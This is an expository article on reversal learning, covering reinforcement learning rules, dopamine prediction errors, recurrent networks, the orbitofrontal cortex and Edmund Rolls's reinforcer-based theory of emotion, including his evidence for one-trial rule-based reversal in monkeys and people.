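# Fast reversal in recurrent networks and prefrontal cortex, and Rolls's theory of emotion

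## Reversal tasks, reinforcement learning and recurrent networks

Reversal learning is the ability to switch from a choice that is no longer rewarded to one that now is. Psychologists and neuroscientists test it with reversal tasks, in which the reward moves without warning from one of two options to the other. People, monkeys, rats and some artificial neural networks can all do this, but they differ a lot in how quickly they switch, and that speed is evidence about the kind of learning involved.

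### The task

In the classic version, described in *The neural basis of reversal learning* (Izquierdo, Brigman and colleagues, 2017), an experimenter trains a subject to tell apart two pictures or two places by rewarding every choice of one and no choice of the other. Once the subject chooses well enough to meet a set criterion, the experimenter swaps the outcomes and continues until the subject meets the criterion again. A macaque may push aside one of two objects to look for food in the well beneath it, a rat may poke its nose at a touchscreen, and a human volunteer mostly presses keys for money or just for a message that the answer was right. Macaques often go through more than seven reversals in the standard apparatus, while rodents often get only one. A subject that has been through many reversals has had the chance to learn that options reverse.

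In the deterministic form of the task, the good option is always rewarded and the bad one never is. The macaques in *Contrasting Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Amygdala in Credit Assignment and Learning* did a task of this sort. In each session, two new stimuli appeared on the left and right of a screen in random positions. The animal touched a sensor to pick one, and received juice only for the correct choice. A subject who knows that rewards are this reliable can conclude from a single missing reward that the options have swapped. Such a subject can use a simple rule called win-stay/lose-shift, which means repeating a choice that was rewarded and switching after one that was not.

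That rule is unreliable in the probabilistic form of the task. In *Perseveration and Shifting in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, volunteers chose between a red and a green stimulus. One was correct 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities switched after 40 trials. A missing reward on the better option could therefore result from either chance or a reversal. In *Adaptive learning under expected and unexpected uncertainty*, Soltani and Izquierdo (2019) distinguish the range of outcomes that a subject typically experiences from variability that reflects a real change in the environment, and argue that successful learning depends on telling them apart.

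Reversals are hard to detect when rewards are probabilistic. Suppose a subject in an 80/20 task thinks there is a 1 in 40 chance that a reversal has just happened, and then the favoured option goes unrewarded. A failure is four times as likely if the options have swapped (80% against 20%), but this raises the probability of a reversal to only about 9%. A second consecutive failure raises it to 29% and a third to 62%. A sensible subject should therefore tolerate one or two failures before switching, and a subject who switches at the first will often abandon the better option. This difficulty is a large part of why researchers who work with people nearly always use the probabilistic task. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, people solve the deterministic version too fast for it to reveal much.

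Izquierdo and colleagues think the evidence has moved beyond researchers' long-held view that reversal tasks measure inhibition, the ability to hold back a response that used to be right. On their account, the tasks draw on the ability to learn from rewards and their absence, an estimate of how likely a reversal is, an understanding of how the task is structured, or some mixture of these. Any of them can produce a fast switch, so speed alone does not show what the subject has learned.

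### Learning values from errors

The simplest formal account of how a subject might do the task comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learners that must find out by trial and error which actions bring reward. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, stress that the term names a problem rather than a method: nobody tells the learner which action was correct, and it gets only a signal of reward or no reward. One family of solutions keeps a number for each option, the option's value, and adjusts that number after every choice:

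Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the current value of the chosen option and r is the reward just received. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one outcome moves the value. The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error, which is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. Woo, Balaji and Soltani (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty*, use this rule to simulate reversal learning, leaving the value of the unchosen option unchanged. Fuller versions of the rule add a term for rewards from later steps, but that term drops out in a two-option task where each trial ends with its own outcome.

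This kind of learner is model-free, meaning that it learns values from prediction errors alone, without representing the task's structure. A model-based learner has some representation of the task and uses it to predict what a choice will lead to. Izquierdo and colleagues also count win-stay/lose-shift as model-free because it needs no map of the task, but unlike the update rule, it keeps no running value and switches after one loss.

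A worked example shows how slowly the update rule responds to a reversal. Suppose α is 0.1, a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and long experience has brought the value of the good option, A, to 1. The options then reverse and A starts to lose every time. The first loss produces a prediction error of −1 − 1 = −2, and adding a tenth of that lowers the value to 0.8. The second error is −1.8, which lowers it to 0.62. The next four losses bring the value to 0.458, 0.312, 0.181 and 0.063, so the learner still gives A a positive value after six losses in a row. The seventh loss takes it below zero, to −0.043. In general, the value after n losses is 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 1.

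Reversal is harder still when the other option, B, has a bad history. If B always lost before the reversal, its value is near −1 and stays there for as long as the learner keeps choosing A. A learner that always chose the option with the higher value would never switch, because A's value approaches −1 from above without reaching it. Modellers avoid this by making choices partly random. Woo and colleagues use the common softmax rule, under which the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B))), where a larger β means a stronger preference for the higher value. The learner then occasionally tries B, wins, and starts to raise B's value. Even so, with α at 0.1 the two values need at least fourteen trials to change places, for example seven losses on A and seven wins on B.

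Raising the learning rate is of limited help. With α at 1, an option's value is just its last outcome, so a single loss takes A straight to −1, but B is still at −1 too and the learner has no reason to prefer it. In a probabilistic task, a learner with a very high α also overreacts to unlucky trials. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, notes more generally that model-free learners can need a lot of experience and can be inflexible when the environment changes, which fits poorly with how adaptable animals are.

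### Dopamine and synapses

The idea that errors drive learning came from animal experiments well before anyone tied it to a brain signal. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) gives an important place to Leon Kamin's discovery of blocking in rats. If a rat has already learned that one cue fully predicts an outcome, it learns nothing new about a second cue that is then presented with the first. Pairing in time alone cannot explain blocking, but it makes sense if learning stops once nothing surprising happens, an idea the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972 turned into an equation.

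In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked these errors to the brain by comparing the errors that a reinforcement learning algorithm computes with recordings from macaques. The recordings came from midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine. Between 55% and 80% of the recorded cells followed the pattern of r − Q: they fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, did not change their firing when a fully predicted reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Later experiments tested causation. In one that Dudhabhate and Costa single out, researchers used light to stimulate dopamine cells in rats, and the rats then learned about a cue that blocking would otherwise have kept them from learning about.

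In the standard account, dopamine cells broadcast the prediction error, above all to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex, where it changes the synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A better-than-expected outcome strengthens the connections that led to the choice, and a disappointing one weakens them. On this view, synapses store the value of each option, and the update rule describes how they change from trial to trial. At a reversal, the previously better option produces a run of negative errors and the newly better one a run of positive errors, as *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* (Deng, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes, and the connections change until choices switch.

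The account has been very successful, and Schultz (2024) restated its core in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, but it no longer explains everything that dopamine does. Dopamine cells that project to different regions behave differently, and some show nothing like a reward prediction error. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release in the striatum of rats and found that it also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*). Dudhabhate and Costa expect the original framework to be either much improved or abandoned. It still works well for simple reward tasks and remains the natural baseline for reversal. If values are stored in synapses and each error changes them a little, reversal should be gradual.

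### Memory in weights and memory in activity

Synapses are not the only place where a brain could keep a value. An artificial neural network makes the alternative easy to see. Such a network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength or weight, and each unit computes its activity from the weighted sum of the activities that reach it. In a feedforward network signals run one way, from input to output, and once an input has passed through nothing of it remains. A recurrent network has loops. At every time step the units receive the new input together with their own activity from the step before:

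h_t = f(W h_{t−1} + U x_t)

Here h_t is the activity of the units at step t and x_t is the input. W and U are the weights, and f is a function that keeps activity within bounds. Because h_t depends on h_{t−1}, which depends on h_{t−2} and so on, the activity can retain information about past events while W and U stay fixed.

A toy network with one such unit can reverse in a single trial. The unit's activity h ranges from −1 to 1, with 1 standing for "choose left" and −1 for "choose right". At each step the unit adds an input x to twice its own last activity and limits the result to that range. With no input, a unit at 1 computes 2 × 1 + 0 = 2, which is cut to 1, so it stays at 1 indefinitely. Other units send x = 3 after any outcome that favours the left (a reward there, or a missing reward on the right) and x = −3 after any outcome that favours the right. One unrewarded choice of the left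 therefore gives 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, and the unit now holds "choose right" with its feedback weight still at 2.

That unit works only because someone picked the 2 and the 3 by hand. Real networks have to acquire suitable weights through training, and there is good evidence that they can. In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025) trained recurrent networks on a task in which one option was rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, with one reversal in the middle part of each block of trials. The activity of a single unit in these networks fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and a trial lasts 500 milliseconds, so on its own a unit would keep about one part in seventy billion of its activity from one trial to the next. The trained networks nevertheless kept choosing their preferred option through occasional misses, then switched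 abruptly when the misses continued. Only the loops between units can have carried the information from trial to trial.

Kim and colleagues trained their networks with target choices to copy, rather than with reward. The targets came from a statistical model of when a reversal had probably occurred. Their result therefore bears on what activity can hold, but it provides little evidence about whether reward alone could teach a network to hold it. Botvinick and colleagues review work that addresses this question. In that work, slow training by reward on many related tasks leaves a recurrent network able to adapt to new ones with its weights fixed, an effect called meta-reinforcement learning.

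A value stored in the weights survives when activity dies away, such as overnight, but changing it takes a learning step, and learning steps are usually small so that one odd outcome does not overwrite a long history. A value stored in activity can change as soon as the next input arrives, but it is lost if the activity is reset. Experimenters can tell the two apart by freezing the weights, because only a learner that stores values in its activity keeps adapting.

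Whether learning occurs in synaptic weights or in activity is a separate question from whether it is model-free or model-based. The update rule Q ← Q + α(r − Q) does not specify where Q is stored. The standard dopamine account places it in synapses, but a recurrent network could also hold Q as a level of activity and carry out the same update, slowly or quickly, through its feedback connections. Evidence that a network or an animal reverses without changing any weights therefore does not show what it is computing.

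### The orbitofrontal cortex

Much of the research on reversal in the brain concerns the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes in front of the areas that control movement. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), on its underside just above the eye sockets, represents the reward value of stimuli. Kim and colleagues compared their networks with monkey recordings from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies higher up on the outer surface, so a match with those recordings does not establish a match with the OFC.

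The OFC became prominent in research on reversal learning because of the effects of damaging it. Deng and colleagues describe an early experiment in which macaques without an intact OFC took much longer than normal animals to learn the new choice after a reversal, and hardly got faster over repeated reversals. They also report later work that attributed this impairment to damage to nerve fibres in the region rather than to the loss of its own cells, so the early result is weaker evidence about what OFC cells do than it first appeared. Comparisons between species also need care, because the part of the OFC usually studied in rats may not correspond to the part studied in monkeys.

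The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers elicit and that serve as goals for flexible action. He ties this kind of flexibility to emotion and to fast reversal in the OFC. Some recurrent networks also reverse quickly, on fixed weights, and their activity resembles recordings from prefrontal cortex. The question is whether they have the same kind of flexibility.

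## What Rolls means by emotion and by flexibility

Rolls has long tied emotion to reward and punishment, though he has narrowed the idea over time. In *A Theory of Emotion, and its Application to Understanding the Neural Basis*, Rolls (1990) proposed that emotions are states that reinforcing stimuli produce. On that account, the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, helped link stimuli with rewards, and the OFC corrected behaviour when those links changed. In *Emotion and decision-making explained*, Rolls (2014) added that the rewards and punishers must be goals, and that goals must direct behaviour "independently of pre-specified responses or habits". In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) goes further and excludes habits from the definition.

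### Reinforcers and the states they elicit

In the 2025 version, emotions are states with particular functions, elicited by the delivery, omission or ending of a reward or punisher. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will escape from or avoid. Rolls calls both instrumental reinforcers, meaning stimuli that change how likely an action is in future when their delivery, omission or ending depends on that action. Food is a reinforcer if a rat presses a lever more often once presses bring food, and a shock is a reinforcer if the rat presses less often once presses bring a shock.

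This is an operational definition, because an experimenter can find out whether something is a reinforcer by watching what the animal does, without knowing what the animal feels. Rolls says explicitly that calling something a punisher does not imply that it feels like anything in particular. The definition is also much broader than the everyday meaning of "emotion", since it counts the pleasure of ice cream on the tongue as an emotional state, as well as grief.

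Rolls sorts emotions first by whether a reward or punisher arrives, fails to come, or stops. A reward that arrives, such as praise or a large win, produces happiness. A punisher that arrives, such as an angry face or the sound of a bus bearing down, produces fear. When an expected reward fails to come, or a reward stops, the individual feels frustration or anger if some action might still help, and sadness or grief if none can. When an expected punisher fails to come, or a pain stops, the individual feels relief. Stronger reinforcers produce stronger emotions.

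A bereaved person can do nothing to get a lost friend back, so their grief has no action to guide. Grief still fits Rolls's definition of emotion if "instrumental" describes the kind of thing the person has lost, something they would have worked for, rather than what they are doing at the time.

Those few contingencies alone would give only a short list of emotions, and most of the variety comes from the reinforcers. Rolls estimates that there are about 100 primary reinforcers, which are specified by different genes and work without learning. They include pain, pleasant touch and, for a hungry animal, the taste of food. The contingencies apply to each reinforcer separately, so missing out on ice cream feels quite different from missing out on a touch. Other stimuli become secondary reinforcers by association, as the sight of a food does when it regularly comes before the flavour. These add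 variety too, because the same touch on the arm can elicit very different emotions depending on who gives it. A stimulus can also have several associations, and Rolls traces conflict and guilt to stimuli that signal both a reward and a punisher.

The figure of 100 is approximate, and Rolls concedes that some entries on his list may turn out to be secondary, but his definition of emotion does not depend on the number. The definition also covers more than responses to simple stimuli. Working out whether an event is good or bad can take a lot of thought, and the memory of a reinforcing event can elicit an emotion just as the event did.

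Rolls separates emotion from motivation by timing. Motivation is the state of an animal that anticipates a reinforcer and works for it, and emotion is the state that follows when the reinforcer arrives or fails to arrive. In his example, a gamble has a 50% chance of delivering fruit juice with a value of 1. Before the outcome, the motivational state has a value of 0.5, the probability multiplied by the value of the juice. Afterwards, the emotional state has a value of 1 if the juice comes and 0 if it does not.

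That last number, 0, fits awkwardly with the rest of the scheme. Missing an expected reward should cause frustration or disappointment, but 0 is also the value of an ordinary moment in which the animal expected nothing and got nothing. The reward prediction error separates the two, since it is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the missed juice and 0 for the ordinary moment. An account of frustration therefore needs the expectation as well as the outcome. Rolls could include the expectation, because he reports that some OFC cells in macaques fire when an expected reward does not come.

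### Two stages of learning

In the first stage of emotional learning, an animal learns that a stimulus goes with a primary reinforcer, for example that the sight of a certain fruit goes with a sweet taste. The sight alone then elicits an emotional state, which Rolls equates with a signal of expected value. In the second stage, the animal learns what to do to get the reward, such as picking the fruit from a tree. Rolls places the first stage mainly in the OFC and the second in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe that receives value signals from the OFC.

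The first stage can take as little as one trial. Someone who puts an unfamiliar object in their mouth and finds it sweet will reach for it next time. If the object later tastes salty, they will stop reaching for it and may push it away. The second stage is often slower because the animal may need trial and error to find an action that works, though an action it learned for another reward sometimes works.

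Splitting the learning in this way lets the animal use any action it has to obtain a stimulus once it knows the stimulus is good. It can also compare several rewards before committing to an action.

### Why genes would specify goals

Rolls uses this arrangement to explain why emotions evolved. Genes sometimes specify behaviour directly, as when chickens peck at small grains, which may be food. But specifying a separate response to every useful stimulus would take a lot of genetic information, any item of which could contain an error, and the responses would serve the animal badly once its environment changed. If genes instead specify what is rewarding, the animal can learn how to get it. For example, a gene that makes sweetness rewarding is equally useful whether the animal has to climb for fruit or steal it.

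Animals can learn some goals without having a gene for each one. An animal that lacks a particular vitamin has to learn which food supplies it. Its condition improves some time after it eats the food, it associates the improvement with the flavour, and it chooses that food later. Rolls suggests that a few general social rewards, such as acceptance by a group, could support many learned ones.

Evolution must also have set the strengths of rewards so that food is the stronger reward when nutrients are low and water is the stronger one when thirst is the greater danger. The value of a particular food changes even within a meal. A person who has eaten a lot of one food comes to rate its pleasantness at zero but still finds other foods attractive, an effect called sensory-specific satiety. So genes may make food a goal without fixing how rewarding a given food is at a given moment.

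This argument about good design makes a reasonable case that control by goals would help genes to spread. But it gives no independent evidence for calling the state between stimulus and action an emotion, which Rolls does by definition.

### What "instrumental" has to mean

In *Reinforcement and punishment*, a commentary on Rolls's theory, Killcross (2000) objected that the evidence for the theory came almost entirely from experiments on non-human primates. Killcross argued that Rolls might therefore have overlooked valuable evidence about how punishment and reinforcement systems relate to each other and about the nature of instrumentality.

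The point about instrumentality has some force, because an observer could not tell by watching why an animal approaches a lever when a light comes on. The animal may be acting to get food, repeating a response that food strengthened long ago, or simply reacting to a light that it has seen together with food, and only the first is action for a goal.

Rolls draws these distinctions himself in the 2025 review, whether or not he had Killcross in mind. He relies on the devaluation test, in which an experimenter reduces the value of a reward outside the task, for example by letting the animal eat until it is full, and then checks whether the animal still works for it. Early in learning, the animal stops working for the reward the first time it is tested after devaluation. After long practice, the response can continue as before, because the stimulus now triggers it whatever the reward's value.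 Rolls concludes that a habit needs no emotional state between the stimulus and the response, and notes that people and animals show few bodily signs of emotion, such as a raised heart rate, when they carry out habits. The definition of emotion therefore has to refer to states elicited while the goal controls behaviour.

Rolls assigns the two kinds of behaviour to different brain systems. Goal-directed action depends on a pathway from the OFC to the anterior cingulate cortex, while habits depend on the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. In his theory, dopamine error signals drive habit learning, which is rather slow. The standard dopamine account of reversal would therefore describe behaviour that involves little emotion.

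Rolls is less clear about how sharply emotion differs from habit. In some passages he writes that emotions are typically much weaker once a habit has formed, which makes the difference a matter of degree. In others he writes that the definition of emotion excludes habits. One could test the first claim by measuring heart rate or, in people, by asking what they feel, but the second is part of how he defines the word.

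His other contrast is with classical (Pavlovian) conditioning, in which an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. The bell can come to produce salivation directly. The dog does not need to do anything to get the food, so it does not need to represent a goal. Rolls applies the same reasoning to a rat that freezes at a sound previously followed by a shock, a response many researchers have used as a model of fear.

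The first stage of emotional learning in Rolls's theory also pairs one stimulus with another, but the pairing produces a value that can support any action, rather than the fixed response it produces in the dog.

Rolls supports the contrast with evidence from brain damage. People with damage to the amygdala lose some conditioned bodily responses, but their emotional behaviour and the feelings they report hardly change. Damage to the OFC, however, weakens reported feelings. This is good evidence that a conditioned response is a poor guide to what a person feels, but weaker support for Rolls's definition of emotion, which does not mention feelings.

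Rolls has kept to his position on the choice of species, arguing that rats are a poor guide to human emotion because rodent reward systems are organised very differently, with a much less developed OFC. He also reports that the macaque OFC cells that respond to a missing reward do not respond to signals of an expected punisher, while other cells do. This finding addresses one part of Killcross's complaint, though only for one brain region in one group of animals.

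### The definition applied to three cases

Euglena, a single-celled organism, swims towards light. Rolls calls this movement a taxis, and because the response is fixed, it does not count as work for a reward. To count, the animal must be able to learn an arbitrary action to get the stimulus. A good check is to train opposite actions. If a rat can learn either to raise or to lower its tail for food, no built-in link connects the food with either movement. Euglena cannot learn to swim away from light to get more of it, so on this definition it has neither rewards nor emotions.

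A commuter who has driven the same route to work for ten years, and finds himself on it one Saturday with no wish to go to the office, is acting out of habit. He passes the check that Euglena fails, because he originally learned the route, an arbitrary action, to reach the goal of getting to work. He fails the devaluation test, because he is still making the drive after its outcome has lost its value to him. Rolls would expect little emotion during the drive. But if the commuter arrives on a Monday to find the office closed for good, he will certainly be upset, even though habit brought him there. A sensible reading is that losing his job elicits the emotion, and that the job is still a goal for him although the drive had become automatic. On that reading, the exclusion of habits covers the triggering of a practised response, and later outcomes can still elicit emotions.

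A rat that presses a lever for food may or may not meet Rolls's definition. Pressing is an arbitrary action, since the rat could have learned to pull a chain instead. To test whether the food's current value guides the pressing, an experimenter lets the rat eat its fill away from the lever, then lets it press without delivering any food. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn by tasting them that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and almost any learner would eventually slow down. Rats also slow down when pressing brings nothing, so the experimenter needs a comparison group that has filled up on a different food. If the first group presses less than the second from the start, the food's current value is guiding the pressing, and Rolls's definition applies. After long training, this difference can disappear.

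A learner that chose only by Q, updated with the model-free rule Q ← Q + α(r − Q), would fail this test however little training it had. Suppose long experience has brought the value of pressing to 1, and the rat then fills up on the food elsewhere. Q is still 1 when the test begins, because the rat has not pressed since, so a rat that chose by Q alone would press as readily as a hungry one. This is not strictly a habit in Rolls's sense, because the learner stores a value, but that value is based on past outcomes and cannot reflect what the outcome is worth now.

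### Four kinds of flexibility

Flexibility can mean at least four things in Rolls's writing, and each needs its own test.

| Kind of flexibility | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of action for a fixed goal | A rat learns to raise its tail for food, or to lower it | Train opposite actions for the same reward |
| Control by the goal instead of by habit | A rat that has eaten its fill stops pressing for that food | Devalue the reward, then test without feedback |
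| Fast relearning of a stimulus's value | A monkey refuses a food object soon after it starts to taste of salt | Change what a stimulus predicts and count the trials until behaviour follows |
| One-trial switching by rule | One missing reward on a picture sends a monkey to the other picture, which never paid before | Look at the choice that follows the first unexpected outcome |

The last two are easy to confuse. Even with α at 1, the update rule changes only the value of the option the learner tried. Switching by rule requires the learner to treat an outcome on option A as evidence about option B as well.

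Rolls includes free choice of action in his definition of emotion. He wrote in 2014 that an animal can perform almost any action to obtain a goal, and in 2025 he counted a stimulus as a reward only if an animal will perform an arbitrary action to obtain it. This freedom is also the main advantage in his evolutionary argument, so it is part of both his definition of emotion and the function he gives it.

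Control by the goal also belongs there. It was implied in 2014 by the requirement that goals work independently of habits, and the 2025 review makes it explicit.

Relearning a stimulus's value is harder to place, but it is better described as something emotional states are useful for than as part of the definition of emotion. One could include it in the definition because Rolls holds that part of the definition must refer to emotion's functions, and the most important function he names is learning goal-directed actions, which begins with learning what stimuli are worth. But Rolls also says that each primary reinforcer produces its own emotional state, and an animal does not need to learn anything for pain to be a punisher the first time it happens, or for a first sweet taste to be a reward. An emotion can thus occur without any learned value. Rolls's account of the functions also sets no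 speed for relearning, which is faster in some brains than in others.

Rolls attributes one-trial switching by rule to primates. In the 2014 text he suggests that it may have been made possible by the granular OFC, a part of the OFC that rodents lack, and in 2025 he writes that it may not occur in rodents. Yet he uses rats as an example of animals that work for rewards, and he describes emotion as differently organised in the rodent brain, which implies that rodents have emotion. If emotion required one-trial switching and rats were incapable of it, they would have no emotion.

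Flexibility still matters to Rolls. He takes the primate reversal data to show that the emotion system in monkeys and people is model-based. He argues that responding quickly when an expected reward does not arrive helps in social life, because circumstances there change fast. He also connects the impulsiveness and changed personality of some patients with OFC damage to their difficulty in responding to such signals. These claims are about how well emotional behaviour works, and an animal that adjusts its behaviour more slowly can still have emotional states.

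Under the flexibility condition, a state counts as emotional only if it is a response to getting, missing or losing something for which the animal can learn arbitrary actions, and only to the extent that the thing's current value, rather than a fixed response or habit, controls what the animal does. Both the name and the wording of this condition are a reconstruction, not Rolls's own. The condition does not require fast reversal. The 2014 text also requires memory, because the representation of value has to last while the animal seeks a goal, or after it has failed to get one, to direct what it does next.

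### Conscious feeling

An animal could meet this condition without feeling anything. Rolls arranges the routes from stimulus to behaviour in five levels, which he thinks evolution added one after another while the older ones stayed in use. The first level is reflexes, such as pulling a limb away from something painful. The second is learned bodily responses, such as a faster heartbeat at a sound that has come before pain. The third is habits, the fourth is goal-directed action, and the fifth is reasoning. Emotional states belong mainly to the fourth level, where they need not be conscious. Rolls describes the idea that this kind of goal-directed action might take place without the reasoning level as a key update to his theory.

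To account for feeling, Rolls adds what he calls higher-order syntactic thought. Syntax here is the ability to combine symbols in an ordered way, which lets someone hold a plan with several steps in mind and reason about it. A higher-order thought is a thought about another thought. Suppose a man plans a dinner to make up with his brother and the evening goes badly. To do better next time, he has to work out which step of the plan was mistaken, and that means thinking about his own earlier thoughts. Rolls suggests, as "a plausibility argument only", that when this kind of self-correcting reasoning deals with emotional states, it may be closely related to conscious emotional feeling.

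Activity in the middle part of the OFC rises linearly with how pleasant people say an odour, a touch or a sum of money is, and a brain connectivity analysis of 171 people found links from the OFC to language regions. This evidence fits Rolls's view that the OFC is at least on the route to the feelings people report. But it does not test whether thoughts about thoughts make those states conscious, because OFC activity would follow the ratings just as closely if consciousness depended on a later stage of processing.

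### Animals and machines

Rolls has contributed to the discussion of emotion in robots, at least by publishing alongside people who work on robots. *Who Needs Emotions?* (Fellous and Arbib, 2004) is a collection of chapters on emotion in brains and in machines, including an early one on whether a robot could have emotions. The editors placed Rolls's chapter, *What Are Emotions, Why Do We Have Emotions* (2005), in the part on brains, and the rest of its title is a question about the computational basis of emotions in the brain.

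Taken literally, Rolls's definition of emotion covers only living things. A reward is anything an animal, including a human, will work for, and primary reinforcers come from genes shaped by natural selection. A trained network has no genes, and its builders decide what counts as its reward. The two behavioural tests are easier to apply to networks. An experimenter can change which action earns a network's reward, or reduce the value of an outcome, and observe what the network does next without first settling whether it feels anything.

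## One-trial reversal in primates and Rolls's own model of it

Rolls relies heavily on one-trial reversal, the rule-based switching described above, to argue that primates do more than learn values from prediction errors. His evidence comes from the behaviour itself, recordings in monkeys, and brain scans and brain damage in people. He and the computational neuroscientist Gustavo Deco also built a model network that reverses in this way.

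### The argument from the unsampled stimulus

Rolls, Vatansever and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Rule-Based Reward Reversal and the Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex*, base the argument on a Go-NoGo task, in which one stimulus appears on each trial and the subject either responds to it or holds back. Suppose responding to stimulus A has brought a reward and responding to stimulus B has brought a punishment. Then, without warning, responding to A brings a punishment. The next time B appears, the subject responds to it. Its experience of B does not support this, because its last response to B was punished.

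A model-free learner cannot reverse in one trial, however fast it learns. In the task that Rolls and colleagues used, responding to the good stimulus wins 25 points and responding to the bad one loses 25. Not responding loses 25 points on the good stimulus and 5 on the bad one. If a learner stores a separate value for each response to each stimulus and has a learning rate of 1, each value is just the last outcome of that response. After several reversals, stimulus A is good. Then A turns bad, and the learner responds to it and loses.

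| Response | Value before the loss on A | Value after the loss on A |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to A | 25 | −25 |
| Hold back on A | −5 | −5 |
| Respond to B | −25 | −25 |
| Hold back on B | −5 | −5 |

The learner now correctly holds back on A. But it also holds back on B, which has become the good stimulus, and loses 25 points. The value of holding back on B falls to −25 only after this loss. It then equals the value of responding, so the learner has to guess.

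Changing the learning rate does not help. A learner that always takes the higher-valued action stops responding to B once responding to it has a lower value than holding back, and a loss on A changes neither value. The learner has to make a mistake on B, or respond to it by chance, before it can find out that B is good again.

Model-free reinforcement learning does not link the two stimuli. Rolls and colleagues accept that a reinforcement learning algorithm could reverse in one trial if someone gave it a model of the task, but they reply that this only shows that model-free learning cannot do so alone.

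The argument rules out learners that keep a separate value for each stimulus and update only the one they have just tried, but not every model-free learner. Izquierdo and colleagues count win-stay/lose-shift as model-free, and when two options appear side by side, a subject that shifts after every loss will switch from A to B without knowing anything about B. The Go-NoGo task is a stricter test because B appears alone, so avoiding A does not lead to choosing B. But a learner with some memory could treat "B, soon after a loss on A" as a separate situation and learn from prediction errors, over many reversals, that responding there is rewarded. The argument does not rule out recurrent networks trained by reward, which learn in roughly this way.

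Rolls claims one-trial reversal only for trained subjects. Monkeys and people acquire the ability over a number of reversals, and psychologists call the result a reversal learning set. His argument leaves open what kind of learning produces the skill.

### Cells that reverse and cells that detect a missing reward

The recordings that Rolls cites most often come from *The Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Thorpe, Rolls and Maddison, 1983), which reports the activity of 494 single cells in the OFC of three rhesus monkeys. In the main task, a shutter opened to show one of two stimuli, such as a green one or a blue one. If the monkey licked a tube when it saw one stimulus, it got fruit juice, and if it licked for the other, it got unpleasantly salty water. The experimenters often switched which stimulus brought juice while they were recording from a cell.

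All three monkeys learned to reverse quickly. After one taste of saline from the formerly good stimulus, they typically licked only for the other one. But in one recording, a monkey kept to its old choice for three trials after a reversal, switched, then went back to the old choice for a while before settling on the new one.

The experimenters examined 463 cells in this task and found 40 that fired differently for the two stimuli. They followed 21 of the 40 through a reversal. Thirteen switched when the monkey did, so a cell that had fired for green when green meant juice now fired for blue. Two kept firing for the same stimulus whether or not it meant juice. The other six were conditional. For example, a cell might fire for green while green meant juice and for neither stimulus after the reversal. The reversing cells took about 250 milliseconds on average to respond differently to the two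 stimuli, compared with about 140 for the others. Thorpe and colleagues suggested that the three types could be successive stages of processing, from what a stimulus looks like to what it is worth. The timing is consistent with this, but the data come from very few cells.

A rarer type of cell, only four of the 317 tested through a reversal, fired when the monkey made a mistake because of the reversal. One began firing about half a second after the monkey licked and got saline, and kept firing for some ten seconds, until the next trial. Another also fired when the experimenters disconnected the juice pump and nothing came out of the tube, so it cannot have been reacting to the taste of salt. Rolls calls these non-reward neurons. They are the part of his account most directly connected to emotion, because he holds that a missing reward elicits frustration or sadness.

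Thorpe and colleagues also tried other disappointments, such as moving food towards the monkey and then taking it away. They found 18 cells that responded to at least one of them, but none that responded to all of them, so they doubted that a single emotional state like frustration could explain the results. Rolls (1999), in *The Functions of the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, later suggested that separate cells for separate disappointments would let the animal reverse in one task without disturbing what it knows about others.

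One other cell seemed to represent the rule itself. It fired around the time the shutter opened, starting slightly before the monkey could see anything, and only during periods when the monkey was treating blue as good, regardless of which stimulus then appeared. The cell stopped firing when the monkey switched to green, started again when the monkey mistakenly went back to blue, and stopped again when the monkey corrected itself. Its firing therefore matched what the monkey believed, or at least how the monkey was behaving, rather than which stimulus was actually rewarded. Thorpe and colleagues proposed that cells like this one might control how other cells respond to the stimuli, which would explain the conditional cells. This was only one cell, but Rolls's later model is close to their proposal.

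In the 1999 review, Rolls thought the probable mechanism for these results was Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together. The sight of a stimulus would then become linked to whichever taste had just followed it. By 2020 he had concluded that reversal in a single trial could not be associative, and he read the results as evidence of a rule. The later view is better supported, because Hebbian learning could revalue A within a trial of tasting what A now brings, but it could not revalue B before the monkey had tasted what B now brings.

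Even so, the OFC does not seem to use the rule for every reversal. When Rolls and others trained macaques with odours instead of pictures, both the animals and their OFC cells often needed 20 to 80 trials to reverse. Rolls attributed this to a need for flavours to remain fairly stable.

### Scans and brain damage in people

Rolls and colleagues designed the 2020 study to match the monkey experiments. The volunteers, graduate students in Shanghai, saw a triangle or an upside-down triangle on each trial and decided whether to press a button. The shapes swapped roles about every 8 to 12 trials. The experimenters did not explain the rules, so the students worked them out in practice trials before the scan.

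Each volunteer went through nine reversals in the scanner. The 21 whose data the researchers used made 181 of 189 reversals (96%) perfectly, meaning that after the surprising loss, they pressed the next time they saw the shape that used to lose and held back the next time they saw the one that used to win. The other eight reversals took two trials. The learner in the table above would have failed on all 189 unless it pressed by luck.

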